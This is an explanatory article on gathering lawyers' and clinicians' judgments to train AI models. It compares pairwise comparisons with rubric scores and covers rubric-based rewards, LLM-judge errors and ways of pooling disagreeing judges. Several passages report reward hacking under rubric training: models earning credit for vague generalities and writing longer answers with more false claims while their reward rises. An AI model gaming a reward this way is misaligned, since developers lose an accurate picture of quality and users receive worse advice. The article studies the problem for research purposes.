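For a comparison, a lawyer reads the task, looks up what she needs in the agreement, reads two drafts and picks one. The form does not allow ties. For a rubric score, she reads one draft and scores it against six criteria that legal experts wrote for this task. A draft gains points for substance, structure and style, and loses points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

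| | Comparison | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| The judge sees | Task, documents, two drafts | Task, documents, one draft, the criteria |
| The judge records | Which draft is better, with an optional comment | Points on each criterion, with an optional comment |
| Median time, all tasks | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| Cost of judging three drafts | $12 | $30 |
| An auditor can check | Whether other lawyers make the same choice | Whether the draft earned each point |

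The costs are the median times multiplied by $125 an hour, the rate Yang and colleagues used for most of the lawyers. At the $1,000 an hour they used for lawyers from large firms, comparing three drafts costs $96 and scoring them costs $237. Three drafts need three judgments under either method, but six drafts make 15 pairs, and judging them all takes about 29 minutes, roughly as long as scoring six drafts. But the scoring times leave out writing the rubric and having a second expert review it.

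A rubric makes a grader's errors easier to find. If a lawyer gives a draft two points for limiting the client's exposure, another lawyer can check whether the draft does that. With only a recorded preference for the draft, she could disagree but wouldn't know the first lawyer's reasons. However, rubric scores don't measure qualities that nobody wrote into the rubric.

### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty tasks

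Legal drafts have no answer key to show which of two is better, so Yang's team created documents that were meant to differ in quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write each document at three levels, which the prompt called excellent, good and intermediate. The levels covered depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity. For each of 30 tasks, the team generated 50 versions at each level and measured how well each judging method recovered the intended order.

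The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and the other 40 came through the data company Snorkel AI. For each task, a lawyer received one draft from each level and either compared all three pairs or scored each draft against a rubric. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from one task to the next. They made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

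Comparisons recovered the intended order far better than rubric scores did. Rankings from each task's pooled comparisons had a mean rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for rankings from average rubric scores (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The gap was much smaller for single judgments. Lawyers who compared two drafts picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores put that draft ahead 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half.

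The first gap is much larger because it comes from pooling many judgments. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time. A developer who buys only one comparison per pair can expect it to be right 66.9% of the time.

Averaging the lawyers' rubric scores did not make them reliable at ranking the drafts. The average score put excellent above good on 53% of tasks, good above intermediate on 60%, and excellent above intermediate on 57%, none of which is clearly better than chance. If the criteria miss what separates the drafts, adding more lawyers makes the average more precise but doesn't make it reflect that difference.

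These rubrics may have failed to recover this order because their individual criteria often didn't separate the drafts. When the team compared two drafts from different levels on a single criterion, both earned the same points about three times in four. In the five rubrics the team examined closely, 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, and most of those matched completeness. All three drafts may earn the same point for mentioning the notice period, for example, even though one handles it much better. A finer rubric might have done better, so the experiment doesn't show that rubrics in general are poor.

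### Longer drafts and senior lawyers

The higher-level draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers did more than pick the longer draft, since that alone would have made them right 99.3% of the time, but length may still have swayed them. To find out how much, Yang's team took 300 pairs that 12 of the lawyers had already judged, kept the excellent draft in each, and generated a longer version of the weaker one. When the same lawyers judged the new pairs, the excellent draft's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

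The team separated the effect of length with a simple model. Let $L$ be what length adds to the win rate when the excellent draft is longer, and $Q$ what everything else adds. If being shorter hurts a draft exactly as much as being longer helps it, then

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

which gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. About 66% of the original advantage above chance therefore went with length, and drafts of equal length would give a win rate of 57%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval for the remaining share that runs from 6% to 57%. It also doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer memo may contain more useful analysis, and the new long drafts may have been better than the short ones they replaced.

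Nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Longer drafts can earn more points for completeness, so rubric scores might have fallen as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much better comparisons would do than rubrics if length carried no information.

Seniority matters too, though less clearly. Lawyers with at least twenty years' experience favoured the higher level 55.7% of the time when making comparisons and 50.6% when using rubrics, the smallest difference of any group. For those with four to seven years, the figures were 74.3% and 55.5%. On rank correlation, however, comparisons had the smallest advantage among the least experienced lawyers, and both the most and least experienced groups were small. The most senior lawyers may care less about length, or may disagree with the prompt's description of an excellent memo. If they disagree with the prompt, their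 low score would be a reason to doubt the intended order rather than their judgment.

The study provides little evidence of how far the lawyers agree with one another, because they almost never compared the same two drafts. Two lawyers who judged the same pair of levels on the same task favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected if each lawyer independently picked the higher level two times in three.

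Eight language models acting as judges also recovered the order better by comparing drafts than by scoring them. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher level in 89.0% of its comparisons, far above the lawyers' rate, but a preference for long drafts would produce the same result. Yang and colleagues did not train a model on either kind of judgment, but someone could use their data to train separate reward models on the comparisons and the scores.

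### Turning a rubric into a reward

Developers who use rubrics for training usually let a language model do the marking, since reinforcement learning needs scores for many thousands of answers. The common procedure, with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has five steps:

1. An expert or a language model writes criteria for each task and gives each a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the same task.
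3. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not met.
4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight. The result is the reward.
5. The program subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more probable and answers with a negative result less probable.

With weight $w_k$ for criterion $k$, and $s_k$ equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, the reward $R$ and the advantage $A_i$ of answer $i$ are

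$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

For example, the model writes four drafts of the software supplier's liability clause. Each draft can earn three points for capping total liability, two for excluding fraud from the cap and one for plain wording.

| Draft | Cap (3) | Fraud outside (2) | Plain (1) | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the judge wrongly credits D for fraud |
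|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | 0.83 | +1.51 | +0.90 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 0.67 | +0.30 | -0.30 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | -0.90 | -1.51 |
| D | Yes | No | No | 0.50 | -0.90 | +0.90 |

The last column shows how a single wrong mark can affect more than one draft. Draft D now counts as equal to the best draft, and training makes draft B less probable even though its marks are unchanged.

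Draft C has no cap, so it fails at the main purpose of the clause, yet it earns as much as draft D. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness of weighted sums, where meeting easy criteria makes up for missing a critical one. One remedy, from *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is to mark some criteria as essential and set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any of them. If the cap were the only essential criterion, draft C would earn nothing and the other drafts would keep their rewards.

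Yu and colleagues also use fixed checks wherever they can. For the cap, a language model would copy the figure out of the draft, and a program would compare it with the agreed terms. The model would not see those terms, so it could not copy the right answer by mistake. On 15 tests of image understanding, their full method beat reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. They did not test it on professional judgment.

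### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of training in medicine and science. For each of about 20,000 questions per field, a language model read a reference answer and wrote seven to twenty criteria. The team gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding known pitfalls 0.9. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

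The best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The baseline was a model trained on the LLM judge's direct 1-to-10 rating of each answer, not a reward model trained on human preferences. The study therefore supports giving an LLM judge written criteria over asking for its overall impression, but it doesn't show whether rubrics work better than comparisons by physicians.

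In the best version, the judge read the criteria and then gave one overall rating, which did better than the weighted sum. The rubric seems to have helped partly by telling the judge what to look for.

In a second experiment, the team trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| LLM rating | 23.9% |
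| LLM rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by an LLM without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by an LLM from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for much of the improvement over the plain rating. The model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' rubrics, which is encouraging for developers who can't afford to have experts write thousands of them. But the model needed reference answers to write rubrics that good, and on a contested task a reference answer is only one of several good answers.

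HealthBench also gives rubric training an advantage in two ways. The test uses rubrics, and in the main experiment GPT-4o-mini marked both the training and test answers. A model that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would have done well without giving better advice. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because that test has fixed answers.

### Physicians' criteria and physicians' marks

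HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, with detailed criteria written by physicians. To learn whether physicians apply such criteria in the same way, Borgohain and Mariathas analysed part of the benchmark in which 186 physicians marked answers against 34 criteria. The physicians gave 60,896 marks on 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion, so nearly every pair received marks from two physicians.

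Physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time on whether an answer met a criterion. They marked criteria as met 77.0% of the time, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree 35.4% of the time. Agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was therefore only about 0.36. Disagreement was highest (30.0%) on whether an answer asked for missing context and lowest (19.2%) on whether it expressed suitable uncertainty.

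Professionals still disagree when they use written criteria, but some of the disagreement shifts from the overall verdict to whether a response meets each criterion. For example, a physician applying the criterion "advises emergency care where needed" must still decide when it is needed. If a single LLM judge does the marking during training, it decides all such cases by its own interpretation, and the reward doesn't show that physicians would have disagreed.

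### Credit for things that are missing

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for a high mark given for information or an action that the answer doesn't contain. For example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it the point.

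In a deletion test, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned the point for a criterion during training, removing everything the criterion required and leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave the point to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed the general remarks instead, the rates were 93.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 95.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate more than deleting the general remarks did, by 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini, but both judges still gave the point to most answers. GPT-5.5 may have left some of the required content in place, but that is unlikely to explain rates this high.

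In training, vacuous credit rewards a model for writing safe generalities. Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench and found that its reward rose while its score from three stronger judges fell. To fix this, they have the judge mark each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, and they count only the lowest of the three marks. They also pair each question with one in which a relevant fact differs, such as the patient's age, and revise vague criteria as training goes on. The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary rubric training. It gained only about 3 on a hard part of HealthBench.

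*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports related errors. The team, which shares three members with Gunjal's, trained a small model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the judge's marks against three stronger models. Early in training on medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that the small model had newly gained credit for, and this share rose to 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

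The most common error, about a third of the total, occurred when a criterion required two things and the answer had only one. For example, a lawyer might write "caps liability and leaves fraud outside the cap" as a single criterion. The judge would be less likely to make this error if the lawyer split the criterion into two.

### Answers that meet the rubric and get worse

Better marking does not help if the criteria leave out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three strong models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the more accurate judge. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when given the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when the rubric was withheld.

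The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

A likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, while only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a liability clause should contain is much easier than listing every way a later sentence might undo it. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench are less one-sided, at 76.1% and 22.5% respectively. The explanation rests on correlations, and all the judges were models, but the size of the reversal makes it hard to dismiss.

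Yang's lawyers may have favoured longer drafts when comparing them, and rubrics of this kind also give longer drafts higher scores. Switching between the two methods will therefore not protect a developer from training a model to write too much.

*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubric criteria before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each training step, so that the list keeps changing. Neither method can supply a criterion that nobody thought of. To capture what the rubric misses, developers need professionals to compare whole answers without it.

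### Making preference pairs from written standards

A developer can also start from written standards and turn them into preference pairs. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, did this with general, medical and legal criteria, the last from about 2,000 provisions of Chinese statutes. The method, CAPS for short, works as follows:

1. A language model takes one criterion and writes questions to which it might apply.
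2. Several models write 20 answers to each question in total.
3. One judge scores every answer from 1 to 10 on the criterion. A second judge scores its overall quality without knowing the criterion.
4. The method drops a question unless answers that meet the criterion also get clearly higher marks for overall quality.
5. From the remaining answers it forms pairs, and drops those that seem to differ mainly in other ways.

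For the last step, let $\Delta_A$ be the difference between two answers on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ their difference in overall quality. The method computes

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

and keeps pairs with a ratio of at least 0.6. If two clauses differ by 3 points on the criterion and 4 on quality, the ratio is 0.75 and the pair stays. If they differ by 2 and 4, it is 0.5 and the pair goes.

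The ratio can't prove that the criterion caused the preference. Suppose one clause meets the criterion and is also much longer, but the second judge prefers it only for its length. If both differences are 3 points, the ratio is still 1. Wang and colleagues use the ratio only to rank pairs, and they say that the biases of their two judges, both of which were DeepSeek-V3.2, are not independent.

They used DPO to train Qwen3-8B on the pairs and compared it with the same model trained on 35,000 human preferences from HelpSteer3, a general dataset.

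| Test | Before training | 35,000 human pairs | CAPS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 41.5 | 45.2 | 45.3 (2,000 medical pairs) |
| PLawBench (legal practice) | 41.3 | 44.9 | 47.9 (6,000 legal pairs) |
| MSLR (legal reasoning) | 55.6 | 45.0 | 61.6 (6,000 legal pairs) |

Training on 2,000 medical pairs worked as well on HealthBench as training on the 35,000 human pairs. The legal gains are larger, but the human pairs were not about law, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well training on lawyers' preferences would have worked. Each result also comes from a single training run.

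Statutes suit this method because they are public and everyone must follow them. Pairs from statutes can teach a model to respect the rules that all lawyers accept, but the developer still has to ask lawyers about questions that statutes don't settle, such as which of two lawful clauses to recommend.

### Rules for collecting judgments

A form can combine comparisons with written criteria. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to guide comparisons rather than to add up scores. A lawyer could first pick the better clause and then mark the few criteria that decided it, which keeps the overall judgment and lets an auditor check the reasons for it.

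Reviewers should not know who wrote each draft. A lawyer who knows that one draft comes from a senior partner and the other from a cheap model may judge the authors instead of the drafts. Removing names is not enough if one source always uses tables and the other never does, because reviewers can still tell them apart. Yang's team gave the model the same formatting instructions at all three levels.

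Developers should randomise the order in which professionals see the drafts they compare. If lawyers slightly favour whichever draft they read first, and the new model's draft always comes first, the bias will look like an improvement. Having a program shuffle each pair turns the bias into noise. The developer can measure the bias by showing some pairs again later in the opposite order. The developer should also shuffle the order of tasks, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones.

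The better draft should be the shorter one about as often as the longer one, as far as the task allows. Cutting every draft to the same number of words may remove the analysis that made one of them better, so it is safer to generate several versions and choose pairs with different combinations of length and quality. Recording the word counts lets an analyst recalculate $L$ and $Q$.

Comparisons should allow ties, or at least record how sure the judge is. *JudgmentBench* explains in its instructions that forbidding ties gets the most information from every vote, even when the choice feels like a coin toss. For contested work, forbidding ties also loses information, because a seven-to-three vote looks the same whether most of the lawyers saw no difference or all ten had firm preferences. A "no real difference" button would distinguish the two cases, as would asking judges to label each forced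 choice "clearly", "slightly" or "guessing".

A developer can learn more from a comparison by asking for a written reason. One sentence, such as "B lets the supplier off for data loss", can show whether a lawyer misread a draft, applied a stricter standard or wanted something different for the client. Writing reasons takes time, so a developer may ask for them on every fifth pair and on all pairs where lawyers disagree. The reasons are evidence about a judgment and may be incomplete, as the experts' written criteria were in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

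Judges should know the subject of the work they compare. Yang's team let lawyers skip tasks outside their field, and skip rates ranged from zero on some tasks to 22.2% on a summary of a credit agreement for a securities filing. A lawyer who has never seen such a filing can still compare two summaries, but may have to rely mostly on style and length. The form should therefore record each judge's field and years of experience. For a liability clause, it should also record whether the lawyer usually acts for suppliers or customers, because a panel drawn entirely from one side may unanimously favor a clause that the other side would refuse to sign.

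## Combining the judgments of professionals who disagree

After professionals compare the answers, the developer has to combine their judgments into one training signal. The usual way is to pool all the comparisons and fit one Bradley–Terry score per answer. The fit ignores who made each comparison, so it treats a disagreement between two schools of medicine the same way as an accidental click.

Suppose a man with a small, slow-growing prostate tumour asks an AI system what to do. Reply A advises surgery now, reply B advises regular tests, with surgery if the tumour grows, and reply C advises waiting for symptoms. On a panel of clinicians, 55% rank the replies A, B, C. The other 45% think surgery would harm this man more than the tumour would, and rank the replies B, C, A.

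| Pair | Clinicians who prefer the first | Pooled fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

If each pair appears equally often in the data, the best-fitting scores are 0.53 for B, 0 for A and -0.99 for C. These scores put B first and predict that 63% of clinicians prefer B to A, but 55% actually prefer A. If the developer removes C, which no clinician ranked first, and fits the scores again, A comes first.

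If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, training with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would turn this small lead into odds of about 200 to 1 for B.

The predicted 63% is wrong whichever reply is better. B may still be a sensible choice, because no clinician ranks it last and 45% rank A last, but a developer who wants that compromise should choose it deliberately.

### Why pooling works like a Borda count

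Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain this result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the school of medicine a clinician belongs to. They prove that if every answer can have its own score and there is enough data, pooled fitting ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of votes it wins against the other answers.

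A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives a short proof. At the best fit, moving any one score up or down no longer reduces the loss. For equal numbers of each pair, this requires that for every answer $i$

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

The left side is the number of wins the fit predicts, and the right side is the number actually received from the judges. For B, the predicted wins are 0.63 + 0.82 = 1.45, and the actual wins are 0.45 + 1 = 1.45. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores must be in the same order as the actual wins. The Borda counts are 0.725 for B, 0.55 for A and 0.225 for C.

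The count is an average over rival answers, so it depends on which answers the developer sampled. If the sample also includes eight rewordings of B that clinicians find exactly as good as the original, A comes first again, with 0.55 against 0.545. Language models produce such near-copies routinely. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many others close to them, but someone must first define when two answers are close, and similar wording is not a sufficient test.

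Judges can also exploit the rule. If the 55% falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B's count would fall to 0.45 and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that anyone whose votes train a model may have a motive to misreport their preferences, and lawyers who act for suppliers have an obvious one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks answers by their average value to the judges if the hidden differences add independent random noise of the same kind to every answer. Slips behave roughly like that. Opposed views about surgery don't, because they raise A's value for some clinicians and lower it for others. The team's example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on college admission. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Pooled training removes the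 information, which spares the majority a small annoyance but does the minority much greater harm. Votes don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another, and the team proves that no method can always recover average value from anonymous comparisons.

### Majority votes and vote shares

A developer can take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Reply A comes first because it beats both rivals. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to pick an answer that beats every rival as a known fault of Borda-like pooling. But the majority vote discards the size of each majority, so the label for A over B, which 45% of the panel rejected, is the same as the label for B over C, which nobody rejected.

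Majority voting is common in medical datasets. For *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a test of medical reward models, three general practitioners chose the better of two answers on six criteria. The project's more useful finding is that all three agreed on most criteria. It also reports that at least two agreed every time, but this was guaranteed because there were only two options and no ties.

A small panel can also get a narrow majority wrong. If 55% of clinicians prefer A to B and ten drawn at random vote, B wins 26% of the time and 23% of votes are ties. For A to win 95% of the time, the panel needs about 270 clinicians. By contrast, when a question has a correct answer and each judge is right 80% of the time, the majority of a three-judge panel is right 90% of the time.

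*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities when a single judge labels each pair. But collecting one vote per pair doesn't avoid the problem, because the recorded majority on each pair is then one person's opinion.

The alternative is to keep the split as a soft target. For the pair A and B, the loss is

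$$L = -0.55 \log p - 0.45 \log (1-p)$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that a judge prefers A. The loss is lowest at $p = 0.55$. However, this is also the average loss over the individual votes, so a reward model with one score per answer learns exactly what it would learn from the pool. Soft targets help only if the model can represent the split. A classifier can, by giving 55% to one label, and so can a model that reads both answers together and predicts who wins. Either way the developer learns how many professionals disagree, but not which ones.

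### A separate model of each doctor

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) kept track of which doctor gave each grade when they trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale. The training data had 126,522 images, and each of the 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded only some of them. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated her own grade 70.7% of the time.

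The method has three steps:

1. Train one image network with a separate output layer for each doctor. Each layer learns only from the images that doctor graded.
2. Freeze the network and learn a weight for each doctor. For every training image, the modelled opinions of doctors who did *not* grade it have to predict the grades of those who did.
3. For a new image, predict every doctor's grade and take the weighted average.

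Three retina specialists graded 3,547 other images for testing and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. A network trained on the doctors' averaged opinions got 23.83% of these images wrong. Modelling each doctor separately and weighting the models equally reduced the error to 21.86%, and using the learned weights reduced it to 20.58%. Varying the weights from image to image did not reduce it further. An older method, which first estimates how reliable each doctor is and then corrects the labels, barely helped, with an error of 23.74%.

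The experiment is good evidence for recording who gave each judgment. Guan and colleagues think the network generalises better because predicting 31 opinions gives it more to learn from than predicting one average. A separate layer can also account for a doctor's strictness, so the shared network doesn't have to. But the test measures agreement with a single consensus grade, and the weights are higher for doctors whose modelled opinions help to predict their colleagues' grades. A doctor with a well-founded minority view could end up with almost no weight. For framework disagreement, a developer should stop after the first step and look at how the modelled doctors differ.

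The same design works for comparisons if each judge gets her own reward layer, but it needs a lot of data from each judge. Guan's team modelled separately only the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images, and treated the others as a single thirty-first doctor. Few law firms could get 1,000 comparisons from each of 30 partners.

A model of an individual also doesn't explain why she differs from the rest. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from cases where clinicians override an AI system's advice, and estimating each clinician's competence separately from her preferences. Without some such estimate, the model can't distinguish a careless doctor from one who disagrees with her colleagues.

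### A panel chosen in advance

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) also model every judge, but let the developer decide whose opinions count. They built the method to detect abusive comments online. The developer specifies a jury, for example six lawyers who act for suppliers and six who act for customers. The system draws twelve matching people from the training data, predicts how each would vote on the new item, and takes the majority, or the mean if the votes are scores. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result and how often the juries disagreed.

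The data had 107,620 comments, each rated by five judges. Each of the 17,280 judges had rated at least 20 comments, which was far too few to model a judge from their own ratings alone, so the system also learned from how people with the same background tended to rate comments. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on the combined labels. When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

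The judges were members of the public, so the study doesn't show how well the method predicts specialists' judgments. The method also needs many more judges than seats. If a firm has only six supplier lawyers and six customer lawyers to fill twelve seats, every draw produces the same jury. The jury also still decides by majority. On the tumour question, a panel of eight surgeons and four oncologists may choose surgery, while a panel of four surgeons and eight oncologists may not. The developer has to defend the choice of panel, but the method at least makes that choice visible.

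### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that needs no names. The reward model gives each answer a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and predicts

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

This formula can reproduce the clinicians' votes almost exactly, which the Bradley–Terry model could not do. Replies B and C get narrow spreads of scores, with B clearly ahead of C. Reply A gets a very wide spread and a slightly higher mean than either. A developer who ranks replies by their means therefore picks A, while one who ranks them by a low estimate, such as the score a reply exceeds 99% of the time, picks B.

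The spreads also provide a check on a whole dataset:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\mu)}{\text{Var}(\mu) + \text{mean}(s^2)}$$

If $r^2$ is near 1, the answers account for nearly all the variation in score. A low value suggests that something hidden is affecting the votes. The team tested this on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The model's $r^2$ was 0.89 when trained on one half, 0.77 when trained on the other, and 0.53 when trained on both without information about which pairs came from which half.

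They then tested prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. A version of the new method that can represent spreads of any shape reduced this to 13.4% when responses were ranked by the low estimate, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Ranking by the mean instead gave 32.1%, so the improvement came from using the low estimate and not from the more flexible model alone.

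The hidden difference in this test came from two sets of instructions, and it was probably easier to detect than a difference between two schools of thought among experts. A wide spread also has several possible causes. The spread for a long reply can grow because clinicians hold opposing views about it or because they often misread it.

### Separate reward models for separate groups

If professionals belong to known schools, the developer can fit one reward model $r_g$ per group $g$ and train the language model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off:

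$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, among the methods whose training objectives account for groups. MaxMin-RLHF alternates between finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the model to favour that group.

Suppose the first group of clinicians scores A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0, and the second group scores them as 0, 2 and 1. If the model writes A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the first group's average score is $1 + p$ and the second's is $2 - 2p$. The lower of the two is highest at $p = 1/3$, where both are 1.33, so the model should write A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time. The answer would be the same if the second group were 5% of the profession, because the calculation doesn't use the groups' sizes.

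The calculation compares scores between groups, which preferences don't justify. Adding 10 to all of one group's Bradley–Terry scores doesn't change the preferences they predict, but it makes the other group count as the worst off every time. Measuring each group's gain over the starting model fixes this, but scale is still a problem because a group that votes more consistently gets larger differences in score. If the first group's scores were 4, 2 and 0, then under this calculation the model should always write B. Before using this method, a developer should vary the scales and check whether the result changes.

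The groups may be unknown, and anonymous votes can look the same whether lawyers form two opposed camps or are all indifferent. If each lawyer judges two similar pairs, her second choice will nearly always match her first if there are two camps, but only half the time if everyone is choosing at random. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two comparisons per judge are enough to identify the mix of types under certain conditions, while one is not. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter result by Qin and colleagues, that pairwise preferences cannot identify hidden types in general and judges must rank three or more answers. Asking each professional to rank three answers and recording her name meets both requirements with little extra work.

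Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that skips the grouping and fits a small set of weighted reward models that together reproduce the observed splits. For the tumour, two models with weights of 55% and 45% would reproduce the split exactly. The developer can then use each model in proportion to its weight, or show the user several answers. *Hidden Consensus* warns that methods designed for diversity can still produce a single answer if their last step selects one.

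### Training on win rates

A group's preferences can be circular even if each professional's own ranking is consistent. For example, solicitors advising on the £80,000 offer could, as a group, prefer accepting it to asking for more, asking for more to going to trial, and going to trial to accepting it.

| Share of solicitors | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Accept | Ask for more | Trial |
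| 35% | Ask for more | Trial | Accept |
| 25% | Trial | Accept | Ask for more |

Accepting beats asking for more by 65% to 35%, asking for more beats going to trial by 75% to 25%, and going to trial beats accepting by 60% to 40%. These preferences form a cycle, so giving each answer a single score cannot represent them. A model fitted to the pooled judgments ranks asking for more first, with a Borda count (average win rate against the other two answers) of 0.55.

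Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, dispense with scores and treat training as a game between two models. Each writes an answer, and the winner is the one a randomly chosen judge would prefer. The aim is a model that no rival can beat on average:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

For the solicitors, the solution is to advise accepting 50% of the time, going to trial 30% and asking for more 20%. Always giving any one of these three pieces of advice would win exactly half the contests against this mixture. Asking for more, which pooling ranks first, is the least frequent advice in the mixture.

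The developer trains a preference model that reads two answers and predicts the share of judges who prefer the first. The language model then writes an answer, and a blend of its current and starting versions writes a rival answer. The reward is the predicted chance that the model's answer wins, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting version. On a summarisation task, the best model trained this way beat an RLHF model 59.8% of the time, as judged by another language model. Munos and colleagues say the experiment is not meant to show that either method is superior. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in a simple form of this training, proposes a more stable form, and tests it on language models.

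A theoretical argument also supports the method. Halpern and colleagues report an analysis by Gölz and colleagues of how far the average benefit to judges can fall below the best possible. Let $\eta$ measure how reliably judges pick the answer that benefits them more. For large $\eta$, the game solution falls short by a factor of at most about $\eta/2$, and no other method that uses one anonymous comparison per judge can guarantee better. Pooled scores without a drift penalty fall short by a factor of at least $\eta$ in the worst case. These are worst-case results, and the difference may be small on most tasks.

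Game training doesn't protect minority opinions. Reply A, which recommends surgery, beats each of its rivals by 55% to 45%, so without a drift penalty the trained model would always recommend surgery. Preferences can also be circular, with most professionals preferring a first reply to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The model then picks among the replies at random, so two clients with the same claim may get opposite advice.

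### What voting theory rules out

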